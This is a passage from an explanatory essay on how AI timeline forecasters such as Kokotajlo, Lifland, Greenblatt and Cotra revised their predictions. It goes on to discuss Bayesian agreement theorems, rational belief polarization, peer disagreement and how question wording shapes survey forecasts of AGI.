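| Early 2020 | 2050 | No record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

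The early entries are rough. Kokotajlo's date of 2070 is a guess based on a 2018 Metaculus forecast, which gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040. His November 2020 figure is for a "point of no return", not AGI itself.

Between 2018 and late 2020 his median moved 40 years earlier. The change looks smaller for a fixed year, since his probability of AGI by 2040 rose from 30% to above 50%. In November 2020 he gave about a 50% chance of reaching his milestone by 2030. That probability rose when his median fell to 2027, but in January 2026 he was back to about 50%, for AGI by the end of 2030.

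Lifland's forecast changed more. In 2021 he gave a little over 10% to transformative AI by 2036, and by January 2026 he gave more than 50% to AGI by the same year. By Carlsmith's rule, he should have given such a large rise only about a one-in-five chance in 2021, so his original figure may have been too low. He gives some reason to think so. In 2021 he was discounting the views of people in AI safety because he thought the field attracts people with short timelines. In 2022 he wrote that he had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks, one of mathematics problems and one of general knowledge. He attributes part of a later change to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner.

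In 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts to later dates. Kokotajlo said in February that an argument by Lifland and another colleague, Nikola Jurkovic, had persuaded him. They had estimated how long AI would take to go from doing well on benchmarks to doing real work. He added that the argument had probably persuaded him only because a slowdown in pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, had already shaped his intuitions. In November he said that progress was somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland had found errors in their forecasting model and had taken account of evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down.

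Several newspapers misreported these changes. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In a correction, the AI Futures Project objected that some articles implied the forecasters had been confident of 2027, when they had stressed their uncertainty. Others compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median-based figure in the new one, which exaggerated the delay because Kokotajlo's most likely year is earlier than his median. Some also attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo, because the project's website showed Lifland's settings by default. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

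By April 2026 the dates were moving earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave four reasons:

- They switched to a revised version of METR's time horizon data.
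- They added results for new models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.
- They shortened their estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
- Kokotajlo decided that an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of one year, not three, at an 80% success rate, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The first three reasons rest on measurements, while the fourth rests on one person's impression of a model. Impressions can be good evidence, but the overreaction that Augenblick and Rabin found could most easily affect this fourth reason.

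The August revision was smaller. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder at November 2027 and Lifland's at January 2030, each about half a year earlier than in April. They had added two new ways to forecast the milestone, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers.

A simple version of the second method uses three of Kokotajlo's estimates: that AI already doubled programmers' speed, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. In the project's full model, the doublings come faster as AI takes over more of the work.

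The revenue, speed-up and time horizon methods all gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the same person chose the inputs for each. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland looked at the simple model's results before setting his own numbers. The update also makes the forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. Some forecasters already assumed this, but for any who had not, the change alone would bring the date forward.

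Kokotajlo and Lifland moved much closer together over the whole period. In 2021 their medians were 31 years apart, and Lifland's implied a wait about five times as long as Kokotajlo's. By January 2026 the gap was four years, and Lifland's implied wait was a little under twice as long. They had been building models together, so their convergence is better evidence of the effect of close collaboration than of how evidence affects forecasters who don't know each other. They also still differ about slow scenarios. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070.

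### Greenblatt and Cotra

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has repeatedly estimated the probability that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028. At the start of 2025 his estimate was about 25%. He lowered it to about 15% that August, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). By April 2026 he had raised it to perhaps 26%, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026).

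Greenblatt's movement is 0.022, and his uncertainty is about 0.005 higher than when he started. A comment under Carlsmith's essay explains how to judge a forecast that moves and then returns, by multiplying the highest probabilities a rational person could give in advance to each move. The result is an upper limit on the probability of the whole path. For Greenblatt's round trip the limit is about 51%, so the path is not suspicious. Ten round trips between 20% and 30% would be suspicious, because the limit would be about one in 200.

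The 2025 revision also shows that whether fast AI progress should move someone's forecast earlier or later depends on what they expected. METR's time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 210 days historically. Greenblatt still moved to later dates because he had thought an even bigger jump was quite plausible, and it had not happened. Someone who had expected the historical rate could have moved to earlier dates based on the same figures. In 2026, by contrast, several models in a row beat Greenblatt's expectations, and AI completed some software projects that would take people months or years, provided that the results were easy to check. He also noted evidence for later dates, mainly that AI's judgement was still poor and was improving more slowly than its other abilities.

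Greenblatt calls his numbers unstable and says that his forecast moved somewhat later during the week before he published it, just because he thought more about it. Augenblick and Rabin's test would count such changes as excess movement, and in one sense they are, because no new evidence prompted them. But a forecaster who hides them looks more consistent without being so.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power transformative AI would need. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls it the landmark timelines forecast of the early 2020s. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and by 2050 from 50% to 60%. In odds, the first change implies evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3 and the second only 1.5, so Cotra treated the evidence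 as bearing more on how soon transformative AI might come than on whether it would come by mid-century. Cotra's reasons included surprisingly fast progress and a lower bar for what would count as transformative, so part of the shift came from changing the question.

A forecaster can be badly wrong about a benchmark and still have little reason to change a forecast about something else. By 2026 Cotra was working at METR and making shorter-range forecasts. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, at a 50% success rate, was 24 hours. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, though with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra raised the year-end guess to over 100 hours but kept the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of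 2026 at 10%. Other forecasters had told Cotra since January that 10% seemed high, and the new result roughly cancelled out their criticism. Cotra also thought that research needs judgement and creativity, which software tasks measure badly.

These four records are also not independent, so they provide less evidence about how people update than four separate tests would. Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029 around the time of a conversation with Greenblatt, and in August 2026 he chose a slower doubling time than the survey data suggested, partly out of deference to Greenblatt and Lifland.

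All four now also expect AGI, or something close to it, fairly soon, although Lifland began with a median of 2060. There are few comparable records from people who still have long timelines. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, commits its author to a date. It argues that language models still make elementary mistakes, such as not seeing that an event in 2025 can't have caused one in 2024, and that each new model only moderately improves on the last. A single forecast can't show how its author responds to evidence. But someone this confident should expect to become more confident as 2030 approaches, and if they instead concede a little more with each new model, their original probability was probably too low.

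## Should reasonable people with the same evidence end up agreeing?

Two forecasters can both follow Bayes' rule and still disagree, because the rule determines how they update their probabilities but not which probabilities they start with. Economists and statisticians have nevertheless proved that such disagreement must end under certain conditions. If disagreement about AI timelines lasts, at least one of those conditions must fail. Which one fails matters because some failures are errors of reasoning and others are not.

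### Aumann's agreement theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for a claim are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. This holds even if they have different evidence and never tell each other what it is.

Two people have the same prior if they would give the same probabilities without any evidence. Their probabilities are common knowledge if each knows the other's, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. They have common knowledge if they tell each other their probabilities and trust each other.

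To prove this, suppose Clara's probability for a claim is 70%, David's is 40%, and both figures are common knowledge. Let *S* be the set of all situations that fit what is common knowledge between them. Clara's private evidence tells her which part of *S* she is in. Her probability must be 70% in every part, or David could not be sure of it. The claim therefore has a 70% chance in *S* as a whole. David's evidence divides *S* differently, but by the same reasoning the claim has a 40% chance in *S*. Since they share a prior, they must give the claim the same probability in *S*, so the two figures cannot differ.

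Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin that is equally likely to have any degree of bias. Clara and David each toss it once in private. Clara gets heads, so her probability that the next toss will be heads is two-thirds. David gets tails, so his is one-third. When they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both revise their probability to one-half.

Each person treats the other's probability as evidence, which here looks like splitting the difference but can give a different result. If both had tossed heads, both would have started at two-thirds and moved up to three-quarters after the exchange. Two people who already agree may therefore have reason to become more confident.

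In a harder version, Clara and David each toss the coin four times, but neither knows how many tosses the other made. Clara gets three heads and David gets one, so their estimates are again two-thirds and one-third. David's estimate could come from a single toss or from many, so Clara may reasonably give her own tosses more weight, and exchanging estimates once may not be enough for them to agree. AI forecasters have the same problem, because they can't tell from a date alone how much evidence is behind it.

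### Agreement through conversation

Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree, as another of Aumann's examples shows. In a card-game version of it, one card is drawn at random from four, numbered 1 to 4, and the claim is that it is the 1 or the 4. Clara learns whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). David learns only whether it is the 4. Both know these rules.

The card is the 1. Clara knows only that it is the 1 or the 2, so she gives the claim a probability of one-half. David knows only that it isn't the 4, so he gives it one-third. Each can work out the other's probability in advance, yet they disagree. Their probabilities are not common knowledge, because David can't rule out the 3, and if the card were the 3, Clara would not know what David had seen.

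When they share their estimates, Clara says one-half and David says one-third, so she learns that the card isn't the 4. Clara then says one-half again. If the card had been the 3, she would now know it and would say zero, so David learns that the card must be the 1 or the 2. He changes his estimate to one-half, and they agree. Clara gave David new information just by repeating her estimate.

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proved that exchanges like this always end in agreement. But for any number of rounds, there are cases in which both people repeat the same conflicting figures until the last round and then suddenly agree.

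The figure they agree on may also be worse than the one they would reach by sharing their evidence. Suppose two fair coins are flipped, Clara sees one and David sees the other, and each estimates the chance that the coins match. Both say 50%, so they agree at once and learn nothing from each other, although combining what they saw would give them the answer. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare, but the example is a reason for forecasters to share their evidence as well as their predicted dates.

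In theory, agreement should also come quickly. *Are Disagreements Honest?*, by the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson (2004), cites a result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. If two Bayesians with a common prior exchange about a thousand bits of information, each worth one yes-or-no answer, there is less than a 10% chance that they will still disagree by more than 10%, whatever the topic.

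During such a conversation, neither person should be able to predict whether the other's next estimate will be higher or lower than the one they themselves just gave. If Clara could tell that David's would be higher, she would know he had a reason to raise it, and she should already have raised her own. But Lifland's published median date for AGI was later than Kokotajlo's every time both were recorded from 2021 to April 2026. The theorem is about average estimates, not medians, but such a consistent difference suggests that one of its conditions fails, even for two people who build models together.

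Some of the conditions matter less than they seem to. Cowen and Hanson explain that people don't need to know each other's exact estimates, as long as it is common knowledge whose estimate is at least as high. They don't need to be certain of each other's honesty, because a small doubt justifies only a small disagreement. They can also be biased, provided that some part of each person's mind treats its own first impressions as data and tries to correct them.

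Aumann's theorem does require a common prior, and he had doubts about that assumption. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann observed that his theorem might count against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily". He did not think this was conclusive, since they might suspect each other of systematic bias. Lifland discounted views from the AI safety field early on because he had a suspicion of this kind.

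### Agreement through shared data

People with different priors might still come to agree if they watch the same events for long enough. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about this in 1962, which applies when neither person gives zero probability to anything the other thinks could happen. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains that, as the data accumulate, the largest gap between the probabilities the two people give to any future course of events shrinks towards zero. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums this up as rational agents who are "not too opinionated" agreeing once they have enough common data.

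The theorem sets no limit on how long two forecasters' views take to merge, so AGI could arrive well before that happens. It is also about predictions of future data, which may not settle what people are arguing about. Clara and David could both predict that AI will saturate each new benchmark within a year but disagree about whether that brings AGI any closer.

*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows how much this distinction matters. In its simplest model, the world is in state A or state B, and two people watch the same endless series of signals, each pointing to A or B. In the standard version, both people know how reliable the signals are. If they know that 70% of signals point to the true state, they can identify that state by seeing whether the share pointing to A settles at 70% or 30%. They will eventually agree,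 whatever their priors.

The next case adds a little doubt, with illustrative numbers. Clara is almost sure the signals' reliability is within half a percentage point of 70%, and David is almost sure it is within half a point of 72%. Each allows a 1% chance that the signals are worthless, in which case any share of them could point to A. Clara starts with a one-third probability for A, and David with two-thirds.

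Suppose the share of signals pointing to A settles at 70%. Clara expected exactly this if A was true, so she becomes nearly certain of A. David expected about 72% or 28%, so he concludes that the signals are worthless and stays at two-thirds. Whatever the share is, at least one of them learns nothing, and they end up at least about 33 points apart. Before the signals begin, each is about 99% sure of learning the truth and equally sure that the other will not.

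Acemoglu and colleagues prove that in every model of the standard kind, some form of vanishingly small doubt keeps people from ending up in agreement, though other small doubts do not. In one common family of cases, people still agree if their doubts follow a thin-tailed distribution such as the bell curve, in which big surprises are extremely rare, but not if the distribution has fat tails, which make big surprises more likely. AI forecasters should be unsure of their own models, and that kind of uncertainty often produces fat tails.

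The meaning of a signal can change as it accumulates. Nuclear residue at one site is strong evidence of a secret weapons programme, and residue at three sites is stronger still. But if inspectors find residue everywhere in the country, they should suspect their instruments. A forecaster could reason the same way about benchmarks. When AI saturates nearly all of them, one person may conclude that AGI is close and another that the benchmarks measure the wrong thing.

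Clara and David would need to see a couple of thousand signals to tell 70% from 72%. Until then, their evidence can't distinguish their theories, and both become more confident of the same state. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the doubts are small enough, there is a long middle period in which people nearly agree. AI forecasters have far fewer than thousands of major results to go on, but their doubts about what a benchmark score means are not small, so the proof gives them no reason to expect such a period.

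### How the same evidence can push people apart

People who start with the same probability can end up far apart after only two observations if they interpret them differently enough. Suppose Clara and David both give short timelines a 50% chance. AI then saturates a well-known benchmark but has no visible effect on GDP.

| | Clara | David |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of short timelines at the start | 50% | 50% |
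| Chance of saturation if timelines are short | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of saturation if timelines are long | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 1.06 |
| Probability of short timelines after saturation | 75% | 51% |
| Chance of no GDP effect if timelines are short | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Chance of no GDP effect if timelines are long | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Final probability of short timelines | 70% | 19% |

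Clara thinks AI would probably not have saturated the benchmark unless AGI was near, while David thinks it would have done so either way. David expects AI to affect GDP well before AGI arrives, but Clara thinks the economic effects could easily come late. Real forecasters disagree about both points.

Clara and David have both applied Bayes' rule correctly, and more evidence of the same kind would not bring them closer to agreement. If they interpreted another pair of such results in the same way, Clara would move to 84% and David to 5%.

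Scoring Clara's and David's predictions would give an onlooker almost no reason to prefer either interpretation, even though the two now disagree by 51 points about timelines. Before seeing the results, Clara gave this pair a 45% chance (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 for short timelines plus 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 for long ones), and the same sum for David comes to 47%. An onlooker who had trusted both interpretations equally from the start would now give short timelines a 44% chance.

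The psychologists Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, asked when the same evidence should move two people in opposite directions. This can't happen if they agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, because they then have the same likelihood ratio. For their beliefs to move in opposite directions, something besides the hypothesis must affect the evidence, and they must have different beliefs about it. In one example, two people glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. The one who thinks Smith is playing white concludes that Smith is the better player, while the one who thinks Jones is playing white concludes that Jones is.

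Two people can diverge even if they agree on how reliable the evidence is. In Jern and colleagues' medical example, a patient has one of four diseases, two in class L and two in class Y. Dr A gives Y1 a 40% chance, Y2 25%, L1 5% and L2 30%, so class Y has 65% in total. Dr B's probabilities are the same but with the classes swapped, so class L has 65%. One test then indicates L1 and another indicates Y1. Both doctors know that the tests can't both be right, so Dr A mostly dismisses the L1 result and Dr B mostly dismisses the Y1 result. With the paper's error rates for the test, Dr A's probability for class Y rises to 82%, and so does Dr B's for class L.

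Jern and colleagues also ran simulations with randomly chosen probabilities in the three arrangements of causes that allow people to diverge. The simulated people diverged in 5% to 12% of trials, so rational divergence is not extremely rare.

It is harder to establish whether real people diverge for such reasons. In an earlier study by the psychologist Scott Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a breakdown that operators had safely contained, and both sides became surer of their views. Many psychologists attribute such results to motivated reasoning, in which people interpret evidence to suit what they want to believe. Jern and colleagues suggest that the two sides may instead have expected different things from a safe plant. Supporters may think that breakdowns are inevitable and that good plants contain them, while opponents may think that a safe plant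 would have no breakdowns. Jern and colleagues present this only as a possibility that the study can't rule out.

Researchers tested the medical example on 417 people recruited online. One group saw disease frequencies and test results that should have made them more certain of their first diagnosis, another saw results that should have made them less certain, and a control group saw results that should have made no difference. When the researchers also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% of the first group became more certain, compared with 22% of the control group. When they didn't ask, the most common response in the first group was to become less certain. People therefore tended to diverge more when they had good reason to, though many did not respond as the theory recommends.

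The philosopher Kevin Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that Bayesian explanations of this type can't justify a change of mind that people can predict, because the rule about averages holds however unusually someone interprets the evidence. Dorst believes that predictable polarisation can still be rational, but has to give up standard Bayesian assumptions to argue for it.

### Should people move towards those they disagree with?

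Philosophers ask how people should respond when someone they regard as an "epistemic peer", meaning someone equally good at judging the question, reaches a different conclusion from the same evidence.

In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga argues for giving a peer's view the same weight as your own. Suppose you watch a horse race with a friend whom you consider as good a judge as you are. You think horse A won, and your friend is just as sure that horse B did. If you could reasonably remain 70% confident in your own judgement, you would also have some evidence that you are the better judge, since you probably got this race right and your friend got it wrong. After enough disagreements, you could conclude that you were much the better judge without ever checking who had won. Elga considers this absurd and concludes that you should think each of you is equally likely to be right.

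David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) presents disagreement as good news. People have incomplete evidence and don't always respond to it well, so they should welcome a chance to discover their errors. Kokotajlo's deference to Greenblatt and Lifland on doubling times fits this idea.

Thomas Kelly (2006), in *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, argues that once someone has examined the evidence and arguments thoroughly, a peer's dissent is not by itself a reason for them to change their mind. As Elga describes the reasoning behind this position, if two people draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, at most one of them has understood it correctly. That person can reasonably hold firm, and the other should change their mind. The difficulty is that both think they have understood it correctly.

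Elga acknowledges that equal weighting seems to require people to give up their opinions on almost every controversial question, although he denies that it does. The consequence for a forecast is less drastic. Someone who gave equal weight to peers with medians of 2030 and 2060 could average the two distributions and get a wide curve that gives substantial probability to both early and late dates. They would not have to abandon forecasting or settle on 2045.

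The view also seems to undermine itself. Brian Weatherson notes in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* (2013) that some philosophers reject equal weighting, so anyone who accepts it has to become less confident in it. Christensen told the philosophy website 3:16 AM that he is less confident in moving towards peers' views than he would be if all excellent philosophers in his field endorsed doing so, but probably still more confident than his own view allows.

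Disagreements about AI timelines also rarely match the idealised cases that philosophers discuss. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* contrasts those cases, in which two known peers have shared all their evidence, with everyday disagreements, in which many parties have shared only some of their evidence and nobody is sure who is better placed to judge. Company researchers know about unreleased models, while economists know more about how slowly businesses adopt new technology. Nobody has a record of correct AGI forecasts that would show who is a peer. A forecaster who decides that someone is a worse judge because that person's dates look wrong is using the disagreement itself to justify ignoring it.

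### Are disagreements honest?

Cowen and Hanson go further, calling a disagreement dishonest if people sustain it by breaking standards of rationality that they expect others to follow. By this definition, someone can disagree dishonestly while sincerely believing everything they say.

Cowen and Hanson start from Aumann's theorem, which implies that truth-seeking people with a common prior should not knowingly disagree. They argue that relaxing the theorem's other assumptions changes little, so lasting disagreement must come mainly from different priors. They think the difference that would explain most disputes is that each person assumes, without much evidence, that they reason better than others. They cite surveys in which 94% of university professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague, and almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the top ten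 leaders in their field.

People readily criticise this kind of self-flattery in others. They object when a school administrator favours his own son for an award, even if he sincerely believes the boy deserves it. Cowen and Hanson conclude that most people break a rule they apply to everyone else, and that self-deception keeps them from noticing.

A rough calculation supports the charge. Suppose one person in 10,000 was an honest truth-seeker who followed this rule, and each of two billion people had 100 conversations long enough for two such people to recognise each other. There should then be about a thousand pairs who no longer disagree on topics where self-flattery matters. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pairs, apart from some relationships that resemble those of cults or fans. Learning the theory does not seem to help either, since academics who accept it continue to disagree.

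Two honest people will still fail to converge if one wrongly thinks the other is trying to deceive, as the LessWrong post *Disagreement Comes From the Dark World* points out. This could easily happen with AI timelines, because each side has some reason to discount what the other says. Company leaders profit from excitement about AI, and their critics may have reputations to protect. Cowen and Hanson would answer that small doubts about honesty justify only small disagreements, but forecasters' doubts about people with a commercial stake may not be small.

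A deeper objection is that people may have no duty to share a prior. Acemoglu and colleagues cite the economist Faruk Gul, who questions whether a common prior makes sense when there was never a time before people received their private information. No forecaster ever lacked all evidence about technology, so a forecaster's "prior" is partly a theoretical construction. Cowen and Hanson accept that theorists dispute which differences in priors are rational, so they accuse people of failing their own standards of honesty, not of irrationality.

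Clara and David's example shows that people can keep disagreeing even when neither assumes they are the better thinker. The two had the same prior for short timelines but different views about benchmarks and GDP. Cowen and Hanson's argument still applies to them. If Clara learned that a memory error had changed one of her beliefs, she would want to correct that belief. Suppose instead that she trusts benchmarks because she trained as a programmer, that David watches GDP because he trained as an economist, and that either could easily have chosen the other's career. Unless Clara has reason to think programmers judge such evidence better, she has little reason to prefer her own interpretation.

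If she and David had each given the other's interpretation even odds from the start, both would have reached the onlooker's 44%. To stay at 70% and 19%, each needs a reason to trust their own interpretation that the other would recognise as relevant, such as a better record of predicting how benchmark results carry over to real work.

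## How much of the disagreement is about different questions?

Clara and David disagreed about the same claim, but in real arguments about AI timelines, people often forecast different events. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) include the arrival of AGI, while the median expert on the LEAP panel expected it in 2050. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on whether the 2027 prediction can be scored, Lee (2026) warns against comparing these two dates directly, because the forecasters were not measuring the same thing.

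Sarma and colleagues conclude that unclear definitions explain "some, but not all" of the disagreement. Wording may account for about a third of the disagreement among AI researchers. But a shared definition would widen the gap between some of the best-known forecasts.

### The milestones in use

| Milestone | What AI has to do | Physical work | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Be good enough that a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI | No | Likely in 2027 (AI Futures Project, November 2026) |
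| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No | 35–65% before 2028 (AI Futures Project, November 2026) |
| Weak and strong AGI | Pass a list of ability thresholds | In some versions | About five years away (Metaculus, 2025) |
| LEAP's AGI | Beat 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost | No | 2050, if it comes before 2100 (experts, spring 2026) |
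| HLMI | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Not excluded | 2047 (AI researchers, 2023) |
| Full automation of labour | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | Not excluded | 2116 (AI researchers, 2023) |

Small differences in these definitions can matter a lot. An AI that costs twice as much as the people it replaces could count as AGI under LEAP's definition but not as HLMI. A definition that requires "every" task rather than "most" tasks also can't be met until AI is good enough at the tasks it does worst.

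The same label can refer to different milestones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which HLMI meant machines that beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The AI Futures Project used HLMI to mean AI that beats humans at every cognitive task, a definition that leaves out physical work.

A single forecaster can give quite different dates for neighbouring milestones. In April 2026, Lifland's median was mid-2030 for an Automated Coder and mid-2033 for AGI, while Kokotajlo's medians were mid-2028 and mid-2029. They were two years apart on the Automated Coder and four on AGI, but comparing Kokotajlo's coding date with Lifland's AGI date would give a gap of five years. In November, Lifland and colleagues all thought SAR likely to arrive in 2027, but some gave TED-AI as little as a 35% chance before 2028.

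### "All tasks" and "all occupations"

The best evidence on wording comes from the AI Impacts surveys, which randomly assigned researchers to different questions. Some were asked when machines will be able to do every task (HLMI), and others when machines will be able to do every occupation (full automation of labour). The two groups should have had much the same beliefs, but their dates for a 50% chance were decades apart in every survey.

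| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap is much smaller at low probabilities. In 2023, researchers put the chance at 10% by 2027 for all tasks and by 2037 for all occupations. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers in 2016 also gave the automation of every job an average chance of 10% within 20 years.

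If people's beliefs were coherent, the gap would be zero or reversed. An occupation is a set of tasks, or one complicated task, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Anyone who accepts this should think full automation is at least as likely as HLMI to arrive by any given year, and the average of many such people's forecasts should show the same. Katja Grace meant "task" to be general enough to include a whole occupation, according to *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a LessWrong post by a former AI Impacts employee.

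Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but suggest several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. That difference could not easily explain such a large gap. By Adamczewski's figures, the average chance of full automation reaches 20% only in 2051, when the chance of HLMI without disruption is already above 50%. To reconcile those figures, researchers would have to put the chance of a major disruption to science by 2051 at roughly 60% or more.

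Respondents may also have thought about when companies will actually automate jobs, although both questions were about feasibility alone. Even Sarma and colleagues' review describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's definition explicitly excludes. But if this confusion explains the whole gap, researchers expect companies to keep employing people for more than 50 years after machines can do the same work better and more cheaply.

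A third possibility is that people think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. The LessWrong post points out that AI-assisted robotics would then need more than 50 years to match the human hand. But the researchers' other answers don't fit this explanation well. When AI Impacts asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by science.

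The examples respondents saw may also have affected their answers. Before the HLMI question, many respondents considered a few tasks, such as folding laundry. Before the question on full automation, they considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then the occupation they had named themselves. They expected the surgeon's and AI researcher's jobs to take longer to automate than any of the 39 tasks in the survey, so they may have pictured harder work when asked about "all occupations" than when asked about "all tasks".

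The former employee's best guess is that the gap has something to do with what people imagine a "task" to be. One possibility in the post is that people think of a task as narrow and well specified, and of a job as also including vaguer responsibilities. The 2023 forecasts give this some support. Researchers put HLMI 24 years away but expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, which suggests that they did not have such problems in mind when considering "every task". This doesn't prove that individuals contradicted themselves, because most of those who forecast HLMI had not answered the question about mathematics.

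Articles that cite the 2023 survey rarely mention the later date. Adamczewski checked 20 of them and found seven that reported either forecast. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also asked for forecasts in two ways. Half of the people surveyed gave the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of arriving, and the other half gave the chance that it would arrive within a fixed number of years. In 2023, people who gave years put HLMI 17 years away on average, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

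Adamczewski's analysis of the question about retail salespeople shows that forecasts depended on whether AI Impacts asked for a year or a probability. When asked for the year by which the job had a 50% chance of being automatable, about 85% of respondents gave 2043 or earlier. If forecasters had a definite probability curve in mind, about 85% of the group asked for probabilities should have given at least a 50% chance for 2043, but only about half did.

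The median answers to the two broadest questions show both wording effects together.

| | Wait for a 50% chance | Chance within a fixed period |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 |
| All occupations | 70 years | 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 |

AI Impacts gives both versions of the question equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate. This choice affects the date more than the trend. Even the people who gave probabilities in 2023 predicted a shorter wait, 34 years, than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

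If the same person would give 20 years to one version of a question and 40 to another, some of the spread in a survey comes from inconsistency within individuals rather than disagreement between them. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable".

A rough calculation gives the size of this effect. Among researchers who gave a year, the middle 70% of answers put a 50% chance 7 to 50 years away for all tasks and 20 to 200 years away for all occupations. If equal numbers of both answers are pooled, and each set follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which compares waits by their ratio, then the choice between "tasks" and "occupations" accounts for about 27% of the variance on that scale. If asking for a probability rather than a year also doubles every wait, the two effects together account for about a third.

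The other two-thirds of the disagreement is among people who were asked the question in the same words. Some of them will have interpreted "task" or "occupation" differently, so a third may understate the share that comes from answering different questions. Some of the rest is probably noise, because people who answer quickly might give a different figure a week later.

### Has AGI already arrived?

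In 2025 and 2026 some people claimed that AGI already existed. Whether they were right depends largely on the definition. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. AI that is far better than people at some work and worse at the rest could meet that standard long before it could do every task. Lee points out that people can say AGI is already here if their definition is loose enough, while a strict definition like LEAP's gives a much later date.

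People who think AGI is here or close often accuse sceptics of demanding a harder test each time AI passes one. Sceptics reply that the early tests were poor measures. A test can seem to require general intelligence until someone builds a system that passes without it. Chess is the usual example, because a machine can play it brilliantly and do nothing else.

Either side could be right about a particular test, so it helps to know what the sceptic said beforehand. If they had agreed that passing would show general intelligence, they should either change their mind or admit they were wrong about the test. A list of tasks is harder to revise quietly than a general impression of what AI lacks. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes that no system had solved more than four of the Marcus-Brundage tasks, and predicts that AGI will not arrive in 2026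 or 2027.

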